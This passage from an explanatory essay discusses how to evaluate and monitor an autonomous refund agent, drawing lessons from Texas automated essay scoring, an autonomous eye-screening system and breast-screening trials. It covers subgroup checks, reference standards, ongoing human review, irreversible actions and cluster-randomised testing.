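The retailer's position is closest to Sweden's, since competent staff already decide its refunds. If it began offering the service at night, when it had never had staff, a less accurate agent might be acceptable, as long as customers could ask a person to review the decision in the morning.

### What carries over to agents

The Texas analysts checked results by sex, ethnicity, income and whether students were still learning English. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on the eye system's accuracy, although specificity was higher in people over 65. Similar subgroup checks are easy to apply to the refund agent. Suppose it agrees with staff on 97% of requests written in fluent English, but on only 87% of requests from the tenth of customers whose English is weaker. Its overall agreement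 is 96%, which passes a 95% threshold even though one group gets noticeably worse decisions. The retailer should also check which way the disagreements go, as essay researchers do with mean scores. The agent might disagree with staff on 5% of requests in each of two groups, but its errors could be evenly split between too generous and too strict in one group and all be refusals in the other.

Comparing machine-human agreement with agreement between humans, as the essay scorers did, is useful where the organisation's own policy defines the right answer, such as how much to refund for a scratched lamp. For questions of fact, the retailer should follow the eye trial and set a fixed limit on each kind of error. Otherwise, poor reviewers make the test easier for the agent to pass.

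The retailer could also follow the reading centre's example when choosing who sets the right answer for account closures. An experienced fraud investigator could spend an hour on each case, with courier scans and payment records that neither the agent nor the usual employee sees. At 30 closures a month, that would take 30 hours. If the investigator saw only the agent's summary, the result might resemble the eye system's laboratory score, because the investigator and the agent would be missing the same facts.

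Texas also kept sending a random tenth of answers to human scorers while the software was in use. The education agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the software falls short of human scoring, the agency pauses the process, reprograms the software and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told the paper he doubts that such monitoring lasts: "People stop checking." An organisation that gives an agent more autonomy should therefore budget for random human checks for as long as the agent is in use.

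### Where agents differ

The three older machines each gave a narrow type of answer: a score on a fixed scale, a decision to refer or not, or a risk rating with some marks on an image. Many agents choose among open-ended actions. An agent asked to fix a slow website might add a server, rewrite a database query or delete old records, and several of these might be acceptable. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a list of cases that call for a particular answer, which nobody can write in advance for a task like this. The organisation can judge the result instead, for example by checking whether the site became faster and whether any data disappeared. But it also has to look for unexpected damage, much as the eye trial recorded signs of other diseases that its system was not designed to detect.

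People also had time to correct the machines' mistakes. Every patient the eye system refers sees an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but not directly to unnecessary treatment. A Texas district can ask for a new score. By contrast, an agent that sends a payment or deletes a file has already acted on its judgement by the time someone could correct it.

A refund agent that pays doubtful claims attracts more of them, so its decisions change the cases it sees later. Breast screening doesn't have this problem, because reading one woman's mammogram doesn't alter the next woman's. Essay scoring has a mild version of it. A teacher in Austin told the Chronicle that she lets her students know a machine will score their essays, and that she once used AI to give them feedback for that reason. If students learn to write for the software, its agreement with human markers on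 last year's essays becomes a poorer guide to how well it will agree with them on this year's.

Randomly assigning individual cases, as MASAI did with women, can miss such effects. The alternative is to randomly assign whole groups. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* used this design in eye screening. A retailer with forty national websites could let the agent decide refunds alone on twenty of them, chosen at random, and compare total losses after six months. With a single website, it could only alternate weeks with and without review, and fraudsters who found a weakness one week would still know about it the next.
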